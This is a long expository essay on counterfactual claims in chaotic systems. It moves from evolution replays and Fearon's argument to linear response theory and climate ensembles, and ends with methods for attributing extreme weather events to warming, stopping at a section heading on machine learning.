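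Blount and colleagues found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor, and none among 9 trillion cells grown from 60 samples of the first 15,000 generations. Bacteria from later generations were significantly more likely to evolve the ability to use citrate. The researchers concluded that some change that made this ability easier to evolve had occurred by generation 20,000, more than 10,000 generations before anybody could see its effect.

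In *The forces of chance*, an essay on chance in history and social science, Klaas goes further and writes that the later adaptation would have been impossible without every one of the seemingly useless earlier mutations. The replays don't establish that. If nobody finds a mutant among 8.4 trillion cells, the rate is probably below about one in 3 trillion, but it may not be zero. The bacteria might also have reached the same ability through different mutations.

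The replays started from several points in the population's history, so they show roughly when an outcome became likely. The music and political worlds could not show this because they all started at the beginning. A claim that the population would have evolved citrate use anyway is much easier to defend if the hypothetical change comes after generation 20,000 than if it comes at the start.

### Fearon's argument for staying close

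Historians have no frozen samples from which to rerun events. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1996 that they can defend a counterfactual only if the supposed cause is close to its effect in time and space. He drew an analogy with cellular automata, rows or grids of cells that change by a fixed rule based on the states of their neighbours.

One simple automaton is a long row of cells in which each cell is on at the next step if exactly one of its two neighbours is on now. If we change one cell at the start, two cells differ after one step, four after three steps and eight after seven. In this special case, we can work out the effect of the change without knowing the other cells. Under most rules, the effect also depends on the states of other cells, and the number of cells that might matter grows quickly. After 100 steps, it can reach 201 in a row of cells and 40,401 in a grid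 where each cell responds to its eight neighbours. A historian who traces the effects of an event must also consider a quickly growing number of influences, but doesn't know the rule that governs them.

Similarly, a long story about causes can sound convincing at each step and still probably be wrong. If each link in a chain has a 90% chance of holding given that the links before it hold, a chain of three links has a 73% chance of holding, and a chain of ten has a 35% chance.

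Two of Klaas's examples from the Second World War show what Fearon's advice allows and excludes. On 9 August 1945, an American crew flew to Kokura to drop an atomic bomb, found the city hidden by haze and smoke, and bombed Nagasaki instead. If the sky over Kokura had been clear, the crew would very probably have bombed the city, because everything else they needed, including the bomb, the orders and the aircraft, was already in place.

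Klaas also traces Kyoto's survival to a 1926 holiday, when Henry Stimson and his wife went sightseeing there. Nineteen years later, as Secretary of War, Stimson persuaded President Truman to take the city off the target list. Kyoto might still have survived if the Stimsons had gone elsewhere in 1926. They might have visited in another year, or Stimson might have objected to destroying a former imperial capital he had never seen. It is much safer to say that Kyoto would probably have been bombed if he had not objected in 1945.

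### Many routes to the same outcome

Distance in time is only a rough guide to which claims are safe. Suppose that each cell in the row instead copies the majority among itself and its two neighbours. If we change one cell in the middle of a large block of identical cells, the change disappears after one step, so we could say with certainty what the row would have looked like a thousand steps later. Claims about short periods can also be unsafe. Macy and colleagues recruited their participants over only four weeks, yet the parties still ended up on opposite sides in different worlds.

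The calculation with chains also leaves out other ways the outcome could have come about, because it gives only the probability that one particular story holds. Suppose an outcome can happen through any of three independent routes, each with a 70% chance of succeeding. The chance that at least one succeeds is 97%. If we remove one route, the chance is still 91%. So even when we can't say which route events would have taken, we may be able to say what the outcome would probably have been.

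Natural selection is a good example. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace arrived at the theory separately. If Darwin had drowned on his voyage around the world, nobody would have written *On the Origin of Species*, but biologists would very probably still have learned of natural selection from Wallace. Darwin's death would have changed many things in the more than twenty years before the theory was published, but the claim still holds because Wallace's work didn't depend on Darwin's.

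The economic historian Robert Fogel made a bolder claim of this kind about railways. He estimated that if nobody had invented them, income per person in the United States would have reached its level of 1 January 1890 by 31 March of the same year. In his account, Americans would have extended the canals and paved the roads instead. Taken literally, Fearon's advice would rule out this claim, because the first American railways opened some sixty years before 1890. I think the weaker point is whether Fogel was right about the canals and roads. A three-month delay is far more precise than the evidence about a transport system that was never built can support. But the rougher claim, that the country would have found other ways to move its goods and grown rich anyway, doesn't depend on the details of what would have happened over those sixty years.

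Alternative routes to an outcome make it more likely only if the supposed change leaves them open. The crew over Kokura had Nagasaki as a second target, but bad weather could have ruled out both cities. Clouds covered Nagasaki too, and the crew, short of fuel, were preparing to return to base when a gap appeared. Similarly, Darwin and Wallace both credited Thomas Malthus's essay on population with giving them the idea of natural selection. Wallace would still have had the theory without Darwin, but it is much harder to say when anyone would have reached it without Malthus.

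## Which claims about averages survive chaos?

We can estimate how much warmer an average July would have been if the Sun had been slightly brighter for the past century, but we can't say which days last July would have been wet. In a chaotic system like the weather, what happens on a particular day depends on tiny details of earlier conditions, while a long-run average depends only on how often the system is in each kind of state. Claims about averages are reliable if a small change to the system's rules shifts those frequencies by a small, predictable amount. This is true of some chaotic systems but not others.

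### Unpredictable runs with predictable averages

Take the rule that doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole part. Gottwald, Wormell and Wouters (2016), in *On spurious detection of linear response and misuse of the fluctuation-dissipation theorem*, study a version with a small push after each doubling. If doubling gives y, the new rule moves the number on to

y + ε sin(2πy)

where ε sets the strength of the push. The sine is positive below one half and negative above it, so the push always points towards one half.

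Without the push, the number is between ¼ and ¾ half the time. With a push of strength ε, that share becomes about 0.5 + 2ε. Suppose ε is 0.001 and two runs start from the same number, one with the push and one without. The difference between them doubles at each step, so after about ten steps they no longer resemble each other. But the share of time between ¼ and ¾ only rises from 50% to 50.2%, and a push twice as strong raises it to 50.4%.

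Each push still has a large effect on the individual run. A push of 0.0001 shifts the number by about 0.1 ten steps later. But by then the shift is as likely to move the number out of the middle half as into it, so these effects cancel over a long run. In this example, only the most recent push affects the average, because later doublings have not yet scrambled its effect.

Linear response is the property that a system's long-run averages change in proportion to a small change in its rules:

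new average ≈ old average + ε × slope

A system has linear response if this slope exists, meaning that the change in the average divided by ε approaches a finite number as ε shrinks to zero.

In a chaotic system, the calculated response of a single run's average to a tiny change in ε grows exponentially with the length of the run, as Śliwiak, Chandramoorthy and Wang (2021) explain in *Computational assessment of smooth and rough parameter dependence of statistics*. For any finite run, the effect of a small enough change is still growing when the run ends. To get the right slope, one has to let the run become very long before making the change small.

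### Ruelle's formula

The mathematician David Ruelle found an expression for the slope that uses only the unchanged system. In words, the change in an average is the sum, over all past moments, of the average effect today of a push made at that moment. In symbols, for a quantity A,

slope = Σ ⟨X(x) · ∇(A∘fⁿ)(x)⟩, summed over n = 0, 1, 2, …

Here f is the unchanged rule, and X(x) is the push at state x per unit of ε. ∇(A∘fⁿ)(x) is the rate at which A, measured n steps later, changes with x. The angle brackets mean an average over the states the unchanged system visits in the long run.

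For the doubling rule, let A be cos(2πx), which equals −1 at one half and 1 at either end of the range, and let the push be X = sin(2πx). The first term is the average of sin(2πx) × (−2π sin(2πx)), which is −π. The second term is the average of sin(2πx) × (−4π sin(4πx)), which is zero, and all later terms are also zero. The terms add up to a slope of −π, so with ε = 0.001 the average of A falls from 0 to about −0.003. Gottwald and colleagues computed the response directly and found that it matches this slope.

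The later terms are zero only because large positive and negative effects cancel. Depending on the starting number, a push can change A in either direction by up to about 6,400 times ε at n = 10 and about 6.6 million times ε at n = 20. Estimating these terms from a sample of runs would take a huge sample for the effects to cancel. Śliwiak and Wang (2022), in *Approximating linear response of physical chaos*, call direct evaluation of Ruelle's formula infeasible for this reason. They separate out the part of the push along the directions in which errors grow and rewrite its contribution so that nothing in it grows exponentially.

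Ruelle proved that the slope exists and that the formula gives it for uniformly hyperbolic systems (reviewed in Ruelle, 2009, *A Review of Linear Response Theory for General Differentiable Dynamical Systems*). In such a system, at every point on the attractor, any small difference between two states splits into a part that grows exponentially and a part that shrinks exponentially. If time is continuous, there is also a part along the direction of travel. The angles between the directions of these parts stay above a fixed positive minimum.

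Uniform hyperbolicity is an idealisation, and Śliwiak and Wang stress that it is sufficient for smooth averages but not necessary. The Lorenz system, for example, is only "almost" uniformly hyperbolic, but Ruelle cites numerical studies in which its averages seem to respond as they would in a uniformly hyperbolic system. Many physicists assume that large chaotic systems behave as if they were uniformly hyperbolic. Wormell and Gottwald (2018), in *On the Validity of Linear Response Theory in High-Dimensional Deterministic Dynamical Systems*, object that this would not be enough to guarantee smooth averages. The system might resemble one uniformly hyperbolic system before the change and another afterwards, and the assumption leaves open how the two are related.

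### Predicting a response from undisturbed behaviour

How much would a small heater warm a lake? One could answer this without ever switching the heater on. Suppose records of the lake's temperature show that whenever it is warmer or colder than usual, half of the difference remains a day later. A heater that adds 0.1 degrees each day would then raise the average temperature by

0.1 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 0.2 degrees

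because half of yesterday's heat is still there, a quarter of the heat from the day before, and so on. This is the idea behind the fluctuation-dissipation theorem, which derives a system's response to a push from the way its own fluctuations fade. Ruelle describes a push as equivalent to waiting for a spontaneous fluctuation with the same effect.

This fails if the push takes the system somewhere it never goes by itself. The Lorenz attractor has zero volume, so most pushes move the state off it. The state returns to the attractor almost at once, but records of the undisturbed system contain no such returns. Ruelle's formula still works for uniformly hyperbolic systems whose attractors have zero volume, because it includes a separate contribution from pushes off the attractor.

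*Revising and Extending the Linear Response Theory for Statistical Mechanical Systems* (Lucarini, 2018) cites a study of a simplified climate model whose natural fluctuations predicted its response to one kind of forcing fairly well. The fluctuations had almost no predictive value for another kind of forcing, where the response included weather patterns that never occurred in the undisturbed model.

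Climate scientists can avoid this difficulty by deliberately disturbing a model. They apply a test change, record how its average effect develops over time, and use the result to predict what a different sequence of changes would do. In the lake example, running the heater for one day would warm the water by 0.1 degrees, of which 0.05 would remain a day later. So running it for two days would leave the lake 0.15 degrees warmer at the end of the second, with 0.1 degrees from that day's heating and 0.05 left from the first.

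Lucarini warns that response theory is of little use near a critical transition, where a system is about to switch to a different kind of behaviour. Near one, disturbances can fade very slowly. If 99% of any difference in the lake's temperature remained after a day, the heater would eventually raise the average by 10 degrees instead of 0.2. A physical lake would probably start to behave differently long before it warmed that much, and the old records would no longer be a guide to its behaviour.

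### When averages jump

In the population model from the third section, where a population of x this year becomes r·x(1 − x) next year, lowering r from 3.83 to 3.82 replaces a three-year cycle with irregular variation, so the long-run frequencies jump. Such jumps occur throughout the chaotic range of r, because between any two values of r there is another at which the population settles into a repeating cycle. Even among the values of r that produce chaos, the averages don't vary smoothly.

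The cause is the flat top of the curve r·x(1 − x). A wide range of populations near one half lead to almost the same population next year, just below the maximum, so the long-run frequencies have a sharp spike there. A year later, those populations move to around another value and form a second spike, and this repeats without end. Each spike is generally smaller and narrower than the one before.

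A small change in r moves all the spikes, and the later ones move exponentially faster. Gottwald and colleagues show that if r changes by a fraction ε, the amount of probability that a moving spike carries past a nearby fixed point is proportional to √ε. Suppose it equals √ε. A change of 0.0001 then moves a probability of 0.01, or 100 times the change, and a change of 0.000001 moves 0.001, or 1,000 times the change. This ratio grows without limit as the change shrinks, so there is no finite slope.

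Even when the slope of an average with respect to a parameter exists, it may be too steep to be useful. Śliwiak and colleagues cite work on one-dimensional chaotic systems with arbitrarily large linear responses, in which an imperceptible change to a parameter drastically changes the averages. The averages in these systems respond in proportion to the change, but nobody could measure the change accurately enough to predict the result.

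We can't infer from a positive Lyapunov exponent whether averages respond smoothly. Śliwiak and colleagues studied a family of rules, chaotic throughout the range they examined, in which one parameter changes the peak of the curve from sharp to flat. With a very sharp peak, the long-run frequencies were smooth and changed smoothly with the parameter. When the peak was flat, like the one in the population model, the frequencies and their response to the parameter were both rough and even had breaks. They also cite a rough response in a model of El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, so the problem also occurs in systems with more than one variable.

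### Roughness that short records hide

Detecting that an average does not respond smoothly takes a surprising amount of data. Gottwald and colleagues simulated the population model at 20 values of r close to 3.8, spaced about one part in a million apart. They left out values that produce repeating cycles, fitted a straight line to the average populations, and calculated a p-value, the probability of departures from the line at least as large as those observed if the true response were linear.

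With 100,000 steps at each value of r, the p-value was 0.15, so the results were consistent with a straight line. With a million steps, it was about 0.00000001. Reliably detecting the departure from a straight line required more than about 600,000 steps. A century of daily weather records, by comparison, contains about 36,500 observations. Detecting the departure for changes in r one tenth as large would require about eight times as much data.

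The number of steps needed also depends on what is measured. When Gottwald and colleagues measured how often the population fell within a narrow range around one of the spikes, 30,000 steps were enough. But to choose that range, they had to know where the spike was and how far it would move, and nobody knows this for the climate or an economy.

Roughness this small is harmless for many purposes. The straight line gives the average population to three decimal places, at least over the range where it has been fitted. Ruelle also expects that noise would usually hide the smallest spikes in physical systems. But a line fitted to an overall average may not hold for larger changes or for a narrower measurement, such as the frequency of rare extremes.

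### Why many parts or added noise can help

Wormell and Gottwald asked how a large system could have linear response when its parts do not. They simulated one visible variable that follows the population rule, with a growth rate that depends on a large number of hidden units. Each hidden unit also follows a form of the population rule, with its own growth rate between 3.8 and 3.9. On their own, neither the visible variable nor any hidden unit has linear response. Wormell and Gottwald then changed every hidden unit's growth rate by the same small amount and tested whether the visible variable's average changed in proportion.

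They combined the hidden units in two ways. In the first, they divided the units' total effect by the square root of their number, so that its random-looking variation stayed the same size however many units there were. In the second, they divided by the number itself, so that the variation faded as they added units. They obtained these p-values for the hypothesis of linear response:

| Hidden units | Variation stays the same size | Variation fades |
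|---|---|---|
| 16 | about 0.00001 | 0.007 |
| 1,024 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| 32,768 | not stated | about 10⁻⁴⁰ |
| Infinitely many | 0.54 | linear response fails |

With the first method, the test rejected linear response for 16 units but not for 1,024. The larger system passed because the combined effect of many chaotic units behaves like random noise, which blurs the spikes in the visible variable's frequencies. The units must also have different growth rates, so that their averages jump at different points.

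To illustrate the second requirement, suppose each of a shop's 1,000 customers buys a product only if its price is below some personal limit. Each customer switches abruptly from not buying to buying as the price falls. If the limits are spread evenly between £5 and £15, every 10p cut within that range brings in about 10 more customers, so total sales respond smoothly. If everyone's limit is £9.95, a cut from £10 to £9.90 brings in all 1,000 at once. Adding more customers with the same limit would not smooth the response. Wormell and Gottwald likewise point out that linear response would fail if all their hidden units had the same growth rate, however many there were.

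The second method shows that adding units can also make linear response fail. With 1,024 units, enough variation remained to blur the spikes. With 32,768, the variation had almost disappeared, the visible variable again behaved like the simple population model, and linear response clearly failed.

The value of 0.27 is weak evidence by itself, because a test can miss a failure when the record is too short. With 16 units and the second method, cutting the record from 200,000 steps to 20,000 raised the p-value from 0.007 to 0.21. The more convincing evidence is Wormell and Gottwald's mathematical argument that the response becomes smooth as the number of units grows, provided the variation persists and the units' growth rates follow a smooth distribution. It's hard to know in advance how many units are enough. With 16, the visible variable's long-run frequencies looked almost identical to those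 for infinitely many, but its response to the change failed the test.

External noise can produce linear response, as a large number of hidden units can. Galatolo and Giulietti (2019), in *Linear Response for Dynamical Systems with Additive Noise*, proved that linear response holds under very mild conditions when fresh noise enters at every step. The underlying rule can have a flat peak, as in the population model. The main condition is that the effect of the noisy system's starting state fades over time. If noise shifts each year's population by a random amount of up to 0.01 in either direction, a spike 0.0001 wide spreads over a range about 200 times as wide, and moving the spike slightly changes the frequencies very little.

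Real systems usually have both noise and many varied parts, so averages in climates and large populations plausibly change smoothly as conditions change. But they can still change steeply, and a linear approximation may not hold for a change as large as the one in question.

### One climate model, run thirty times

Kay, Deser and colleagues (2015), in *The Community Earth System Model (CESM) Large Ensemble Project*, ran a single climate model 30 times from 1920 to 2100. Every run had the same greenhouse gases, volcanic eruptions and other outside influences, with high emissions continuing through this century. Twenty-eight of the runs differed from the first only by a random change of about 10⁻¹⁴ degrees in the air temperatures on 1 January 1920. Within weeks, the atmosphere kept no trace of its starting state, and after that each run had its own weather. The project had grown to 40 runs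 by the time UCAR, which manages the research centre behind the model, published the news article *40 Earths*.

By 2100, the world had warmed by about 5 degrees in all 30 runs, with a spread of only 0.4 degrees. So a tiny change to the weather in 1920 would have changed every storm in the model but had almost no effect on its global warming by 2100.

Regional trends varied much more, even over half a century. *Forced and Internal Components of Winter Air Temperature Trends over North America* (Deser, Terray and Phillips, 2016) compared winter temperature trends from 1963 to 2012 in the same 30 runs. In one run, northwestern North America cooled and the southeast warmed, while another showed the reverse. Someone who saw only the first run might wrongly conclude that greenhouse gases cool winters in the northwest.

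The average over all 30 runs shows the effect of the outside influences more clearly, because the random variations in individual runs largely cancel. If random variation typically shifts a single run's 50-year trend by 1 degree, it typically shifts the average of 30 independent runs by only 1/√30, or about 0.18 degrees. Deser and colleagues found that the average trend showed warming across the continent, reaching 2 to 3 degrees over the 50 years near the Arctic.

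They also estimated that chance changes in atmospheric circulation produced about a third of the winter warming observed in North America. This estimate divides the trend into a part due to outside influences and a part due to chance. It doesn't show what each winter would have been like without the extra greenhouse gases, and attributing a single weather event to those gases is harder still.

These results don't depend on linear response. If researchers simulate the full change in greenhouse gases many times, they can read the average effect directly from the runs, whether or not it is proportional to the change. They need linear response when they use those runs to predict the effect of half the emissions, or of a policy that nobody has simulated.

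The runs in an ensemble like this all share one model's errors. Kay and colleagues also note that the runs started with essentially the same ocean, so they don't cover the variation that different ocean states would produce. The spread of 0.4 degrees therefore measures the effect of chance differences in the atmosphere in this model, and the uncertainty about real warming is larger.

### Do decisions need anything more than averages?

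The statistician Philip Dawid argued in 2000 that decisions never require counterfactuals about a single case. Someone deciding whether to take aspirin for a headache needs to know the chance that the headache will go away with aspirin, the chance that it will go away without aspirin, and how much they mind the headache and any side effects. The two chances are interventional distributions, which a randomised trial can estimate. Dawid objected to methods that rely on untestable assumptions about how the outcomes with and without aspirin are related in a single case.

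Suppose a trial finds that 70% of headaches go away within an hour with aspirin and 50% without. Those rates are enough to decide whether to take aspirin, but not to determine whether a particular headache that went away after aspirin would have gone away without it.

Among 100 people like this one, 70 would recover with aspirin and 50 without. Since there are only 100 people in total, at least 20 of the 70 who recover with aspirin would have recovered anyway, and at most 50 would have. The chance that aspirin made the difference is therefore between 29% and 71%. A larger trial would measure the 70% and the 50% more precisely, but it would not narrow this range. Only further assumptions or other evidence about how aspirin works could do that.

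Defenders of counterfactuals reply that we often need an answer for a single case. A court deciding whether a factory's pollution made a particular person ill needs to know more than that pollution raises the average rate of illness. Blame, compensation and the explanation of that person's illness all depend on what would have happened to them without the pollution. Dawid accepted that questions about what caused an observed outcome are different from questions about what to do and need stronger assumptions.

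Harm is a harder case because it can also matter to decisions. The same trial results are compatible with aspirin helping 20 people in 100 and harming nobody, or with it helping 50 and preventing 30 others from recovering. A regulator who thinks that making someone worse off is worse than failing to help them may want to know which is true. A defender of Dawid's view can answer that if nobody can tell beforehand who would be harmed, each person still chooses between a 70% and a 50% chance of recovery, and should prefer the 70%. I find this convincing as advice to a patient, but the regulator can't use it to decide what is owed to someone the drug has harmed.

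Chaos narrows this disagreement for distant effects because, as with the butterfly's flap, evidence about what actually happened eventually stops helping us work out what would have happened otherwise. Suppose the 70% and 50% were instead the chances of a dry day a year from now with and without some small, permanent change to the climate. If the change is made and the day is dry, the chance that it would have been dry anyway is still 50%. The interventional distribution that Dawid recommends for decisions is therefore also the best available answer about the single case. For a headache an hour after an aspirin, the two courses of events still share most of their causes, and the answer could be anywhere in the range.

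## Can one say how a particular event would have gone?

Western Russia had an extreme heatwave in the summer of 2010. Would it have happened without human greenhouse gas emissions? Climate scientists now face such questions after many weather disasters, and their work on them is called extreme event attribution.

If emissions had been lower over the past century, the weather would have been different on every day of 2010, and that July would probably not have been extreme. But the same would be true if a butterfly had flapped its wings differently in 1910. Asking literally how that July would have gone doesn't separate the effect of warming from the effect of any tiny change, so researchers have to ask a narrower question.

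### Comparing classes of events

In risk-based attribution, the conventional method, researchers replace the heatwave with a class of events, such as all Julys at least as hot in the same region. They use weather records and climate models to estimate the probability of such an event in today's climate (P₁) and in a climate without human warming (P₀). The probability ratio is P₁/P₀.

Feser and Shepherd (2025), in *The concept of spectrally nudged storylines for extreme event attribution*, give figures for Russia that use the 1960s as the cooler climate. By 2010, a July that hot had become a 1-in-33-year event, three times as likely as in the 1960s. So P₁ is about 3%, P₀ is about 1% and the ratio is 3. The attributable fraction is the share of today's probability that warming has added:

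attributable fraction = (P₁ − P₀)/P₁ = 1 − P₀/P₁ = 1 − 1/3 ≈ 0.67

There would be about 30 such Julys in a thousand years of the 2010 climate, compared with 10 in a thousand years of the 1960s climate, so 20 of the 30 are extra.

The region's average temperature in July 2010 was 5 °C above the 1960s norm. Natural variation accounted for 4 °C of this and human warming for only 1 °C, so warming supplied a fifth of the heat, not two-thirds. The two results can both be right because a small shift in the average makes a large difference to the probability of extremes. Suppose July temperatures follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.13 °C. In the 1960s, a July as hot as that of 2010 had to be 5 °C above average, which has a probability of 0.95%. After 1 °C of warming, it had to be only 4 °C above average, which has a probability of 3%, about three times as high.

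The 67% is also not the chance that July 2010 would have been milder without the warming. If the weather in a cooler climate had been unrelated to the actual weather, that chance would be 99%, because only 1% of Julys in the cooler climate were as hot. But the butterfly's flap alone would have given a 97% chance of a milder July. The probability ratio is more informative because it compares the chances of a July that hot, 1% without the warming and 3% with it, and the flap would not have changed the 3%.

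Feser and Shepherd see two weaknesses in the risk-based method. It usually defines a class of events by a single quantity, such as temperature, so the class includes events that developed differently and did different kinds of damage. The method also needs a clear signal from climate models, which often disagree about how warming affects winds and pressure patterns in a particular region.

### Holding the winds in place

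A heatwave usually needs a weather pattern that brings in hot air or keeps the sky clear for days. Global warming can make the air hotter within that pattern, and it can also change how often the pattern occurs. In storyline attribution, researchers examine only the first effect. They simulate the event with nearly the same winds and pressure pattern in the actual climate and in a cooler one, then compare the results.

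Simulations of a particular event have to constrain the winds because two unconstrained runs would soon have different weather. One might have a heatwave on 5 August and the other a thunderstorm, and the difference between them would show little about the effect of warming. Averaging over a large ensemble would remove the random part, but the result would again describe a class of events.

A common way to constrain a run is nudging, which means continually pulling the model's winds towards those that occurred. If w is the wind in the model and w* is the recorded wind, nudging adds a term to the equation for w:

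dw/dt = (the model's usual terms) + (w* − w)/τ

A shorter τ means a stronger pull. Suppose the gap between two runs would double in a day without nudging, a growth rate of 0.69 per day. With τ at 6 hours, or a quarter of a day, nudging shrinks the gap at a rate of 4 per day, so the runs stay together. With τ at two days, it shrinks the gap at a rate of 0.5 per day, and the runs drift apart.

A counterfactual run normally goes wrong because there are no observations to correct it. Nudging corrects it by pulling it toward observations of the actual weather. In the version that Feser and Shepherd describe, researchers nudge only the large-scale winds well above the ground, so temperature, moisture and small-scale weather remain free to respond to the cooler counterfactual climate. If the nudging is too strong, it suppresses those local responses.

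For the Russian heatwave, this method gave a peak in early August of 10 °C above the 1985–2015 average, of which 2 °C was due to human warming. South of Moscow the human contribution reached 4 °C. The 2 °C is not directly comparable with the 1 °C from the risk-based study, which was an average over July measured from a different baseline. The researchers needed only three runs for each climate, because nudging had removed most of the random variation.

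The storyline approach holds the weather pattern fixed, so it leaves out any effect of warming on the pattern itself. Storyline researchers accept this because predictions of such effects are uncertain, while the extra heat and moisture in a warmer atmosphere are well understood. But a century of different emissions would have produced different winds in August 2010. The storyline result is therefore the effect of warming on an event with that pattern, not what would have happened without the emissions.

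### How the two results fit together

Buschow, Friederichs and Hense (2024), in *Reconciling risk-based and storyline attribution with Bayes theorem*, connect the methods with one equation. Let E be the event, C the weather conditions, and PR the probability ratio between the climates with and without human warming. Then

PR(E given C) = PR(E and C) / PR(C)

The ratio on the left is the storyline kind, which applies to an event under given conditions. On the right, PR(E and C) includes any change in how often those conditions occur, and dividing by PR(C) removes that change.

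Suppose a town floods only under one weather pattern, and warming raises the chance that the pattern causes a flood from 50% to 60%. The overall effect depends on what warming does to the pattern:

| Yearly chance of the pattern, before and after warming | Yearly chance of a flood, before and after | Ratio given the pattern | Overall ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 10% | 5% and 6% | 1.2 | 1.2 |
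| 10% and 20% | 5% and 12% | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 10% and 5% | 5% and 3% | 1.2 | 0.6 |

In the last row, warming makes a flood more likely whenever the pattern occurs, but floods rarer overall. A storyline study and a risk-based study could reach opposite conclusions about this town and both be correct.

When warming doesn't affect the conditions, taking them into account usually makes warming's effect easier to detect, because less variation is left unexplained. Buschow and colleagues show that in a simple bell-curve model with average conditions, doing this multiplies the logarithm of the probability ratio by 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the conditions and the event. With a correlation of 0.8, a probability ratio of 3 becomes about 21.

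The reverse happens when the conditions taken as given already reflect the warming. Suppose someone studies a hot August and takes July's temperature as given. If warming has raised both months equally, July's temperature already includes part of the effect on August. If the correlation between the two months is 0.8 and July's temperature is midway between the July averages of the two climates, a ratio of 3 falls to about 1.8.

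Buschow and colleagues tested this on central European summers from 1990 to 2014. They conditioned on the amount of blocking, which occurs when a persistent area of high pressure diverts the usual weather. They calculated the ratio for the exact temperature observed, and counted a ratio of at least 3 as substantial evidence of human influence. Only three summers reached that threshold on temperature alone, but more than half did once blocking was taken into account. The summer of 2014 was only about 1 °C warmer than the 1961–1990 average, but it had so little blocking that even this temperature would have been very unlikely without human warming. In 2006, strong blocking explained much of the heat, so taking it into account lowered the ratio.

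They also distinguish between observing the conditions and imposing them. If dry soil both heats the air and strengthens blocking, then observing strong blocking suggests that the soil was dry. Imposing the same blocking in a model provides no evidence about the soil. This is the difference between seeing X and doing X on Pearl's ladder. So a nudged simulation and a statistical study of summers with strong blocking can give different results even when both use the same weather pattern.

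### Missed effects and false alarms

Feser and Shepherd cite an argument by Elisabeth Lloyd and Naomi Oreskes that storylines guard against missing a real effect of warming, while the risk-based method guards against announcing one that doesn't exist. The choice between them may depend on which mistake matters more.

The climate scientist Kevin Trenberth has criticised risk-based studies for assuming that humans had no influence unless the data clearly show otherwise. Data on storms and heavy rain are often too noisy, so the study finds no effect even if there is one. Trenberth thinks this assumption is wrong as a starting point when the evidence for human warming is already overwhelming. Thompson, Ermis and Athanase (2026), in *The need for multi-method extreme event attribution*, agree that risk-based methods tend to wrongly rule out human influence.

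Trenberth is right to criticize studies that treat a lack of clear evidence as evidence of no effect. But we can be certain that the planet has warmed without knowing how warming affects one kind of storm in one place. In the last row of the flood table, a storyline study would correctly report that warming made the flood more likely under that pattern. It would be a false alarm to conclude from this that warming had raised the town's overall risk of flooding.

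Using several methods can reduce both kinds of mistake. Storm Boris brought record rain to central and eastern Europe in September 2024. Thompson and colleagues compare estimates that warming increased the rain by 7% (a risk-based study), 9% (a nudged storyline) and 7.5% (a regional simulation). A search of records since 1950 found no change in how often similar pressure patterns occurred, so holding the pattern fixed probably left out little of warming's effect on this storm.

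### Starting a few days before the event

Researchers can also let the winds respond freely if they start the simulation close enough to the event that small differences have little time to grow. In forecast-based attribution, they rerun a weather forecast that predicted the event from the same starting state, but with lower greenhouse gas levels, a cooler ocean or both. The result is useful only if the event lies within the prediction horizon.

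In *Forecast-based attribution of a winter heatwave within the limit of predictability* (2021), Leach, Weisheimer and colleagues applied this to the record warmth in Europe in February 2019, when temperatures were 10 to 15 °C above normal. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) had forecast extreme heat as possible about two weeks ahead and as probable about ten days ahead. Leach and colleagues reran its 51-member ensemble from four starting dates and changed only the carbon dioxide level, which they set to a pre-industrial 285 parts per million in one experiment and 600 in another.

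The higher carbon dioxide level was a necessary check because the actual starting state might have been ideal for a heatwave, so that any disturbance would have made one less likely. In that case, adding carbon dioxide would have reduced the probability just as removing it did. Instead, the estimated probability was higher at 600 parts per million than at 285 in every region and from every starting date.

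For the British Isles, they compared the actual forecast with the pre-industrial run and estimated how much the extra carbon dioxide had raised the probability of temperatures at least as high as those observed:

| Start of the forecast | Increase in probability | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days before | 42% | 30% to 60% |
| 9 days before | 52% | 29% to 94% |
| 15 and 22 days before | almost no useful information | – |

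A 42% increase in probability corresponds to a probability ratio of 1.42 and an attributable fraction of about 0.30. Starting the forecasts earlier gives the carbon dioxide more time to warm the air but also gives the runs more time to diverge. The number of runs that produced such heat fell sharply between the 9-day and 15-day forecasts, leaving too few to compare.

The increase also varied by region. Around the Mediterranean, where temperatures were unremarkable for the season, it was only 6.7% in the 3-day forecast. For France it was at least 100%, but hardly any runs got as hot as France actually did, so Leach and colleagues had to extrapolate, and the uncertainty was very large.

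These figures are much smaller than the full effect of human emissions because they are for a case in which carbon dioxide drops to its pre-industrial level only a few days before the heatwave, while the ocean stays as warm as it is today. After about two weeks, the extra carbon dioxide had warmed the world's land by only 0.22 °C. Nothing like this drop has ever happened, but the supposition is precise and leaves the past unchanged until just before the event. David Lewis's rules for choosing the most similar possible world favour the same kind of late change.

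Leach, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *Heatwave attribution based on reliable operational weather forecasts*, came closer to the full effect by also removing human-caused warming from the ocean and restoring lost sea ice. They studied the June 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave, which broke Canada's temperature record by 4.6 °C. They ran forecasts starting 3, 7 and 11 days before the peak, and a seasonal forecast starting about two months before.

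Even then, the atmosphere and land had too little time to cool fully. But the heatwave weakened in proportion to the cooling of the world's land, so Leach and colleagues scaled up the result to match the 1.6 °C of land warming caused by humans. For example, if a run had cooled the land by 0.4 °C and the heatwave by 0.3 °C, the full effect on the heatwave would be four times as large, or 1.2 °C. Combining all the starting dates, they estimated that human influence had made the heatwave 1.3 °C hotter and 8 times as likely, with a range of 2 to 50 times. The estimate of 8 corresponds to an attributable fraction of about 0.9.

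The seasonal forecast alone gave a ratio of 5, with a range from 2 to 9. Because it started earliest, it depended least on the weather of that June and came closest to a risk-based estimate. However, none of its runs reached the observed temperatures, so this ratio also relies on extrapolation.

The short forecasts leave out any effect of warming on how likely the starting state was. The seasonal forecast and the longest of the short ones gave similar ratios, which Leach and colleagues take as a sign that the missing effect was small. They also checked that the cooler forecasts hadn't simply produced different weather, and warn that other events may not pass this check.

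An ensemble also shows how much worse the same event could have been. In *Forecast attribution reveals enhanced heat mortality from climate change*, Shapland, Lo and colleagues (2025) used forecasts of the 2021 heatwave to estimate deaths in British Columbia. They found that even in the present climate, the heatwave could have caused up to 30% more heat-related deaths than it did.

### Faster answers from machine learning

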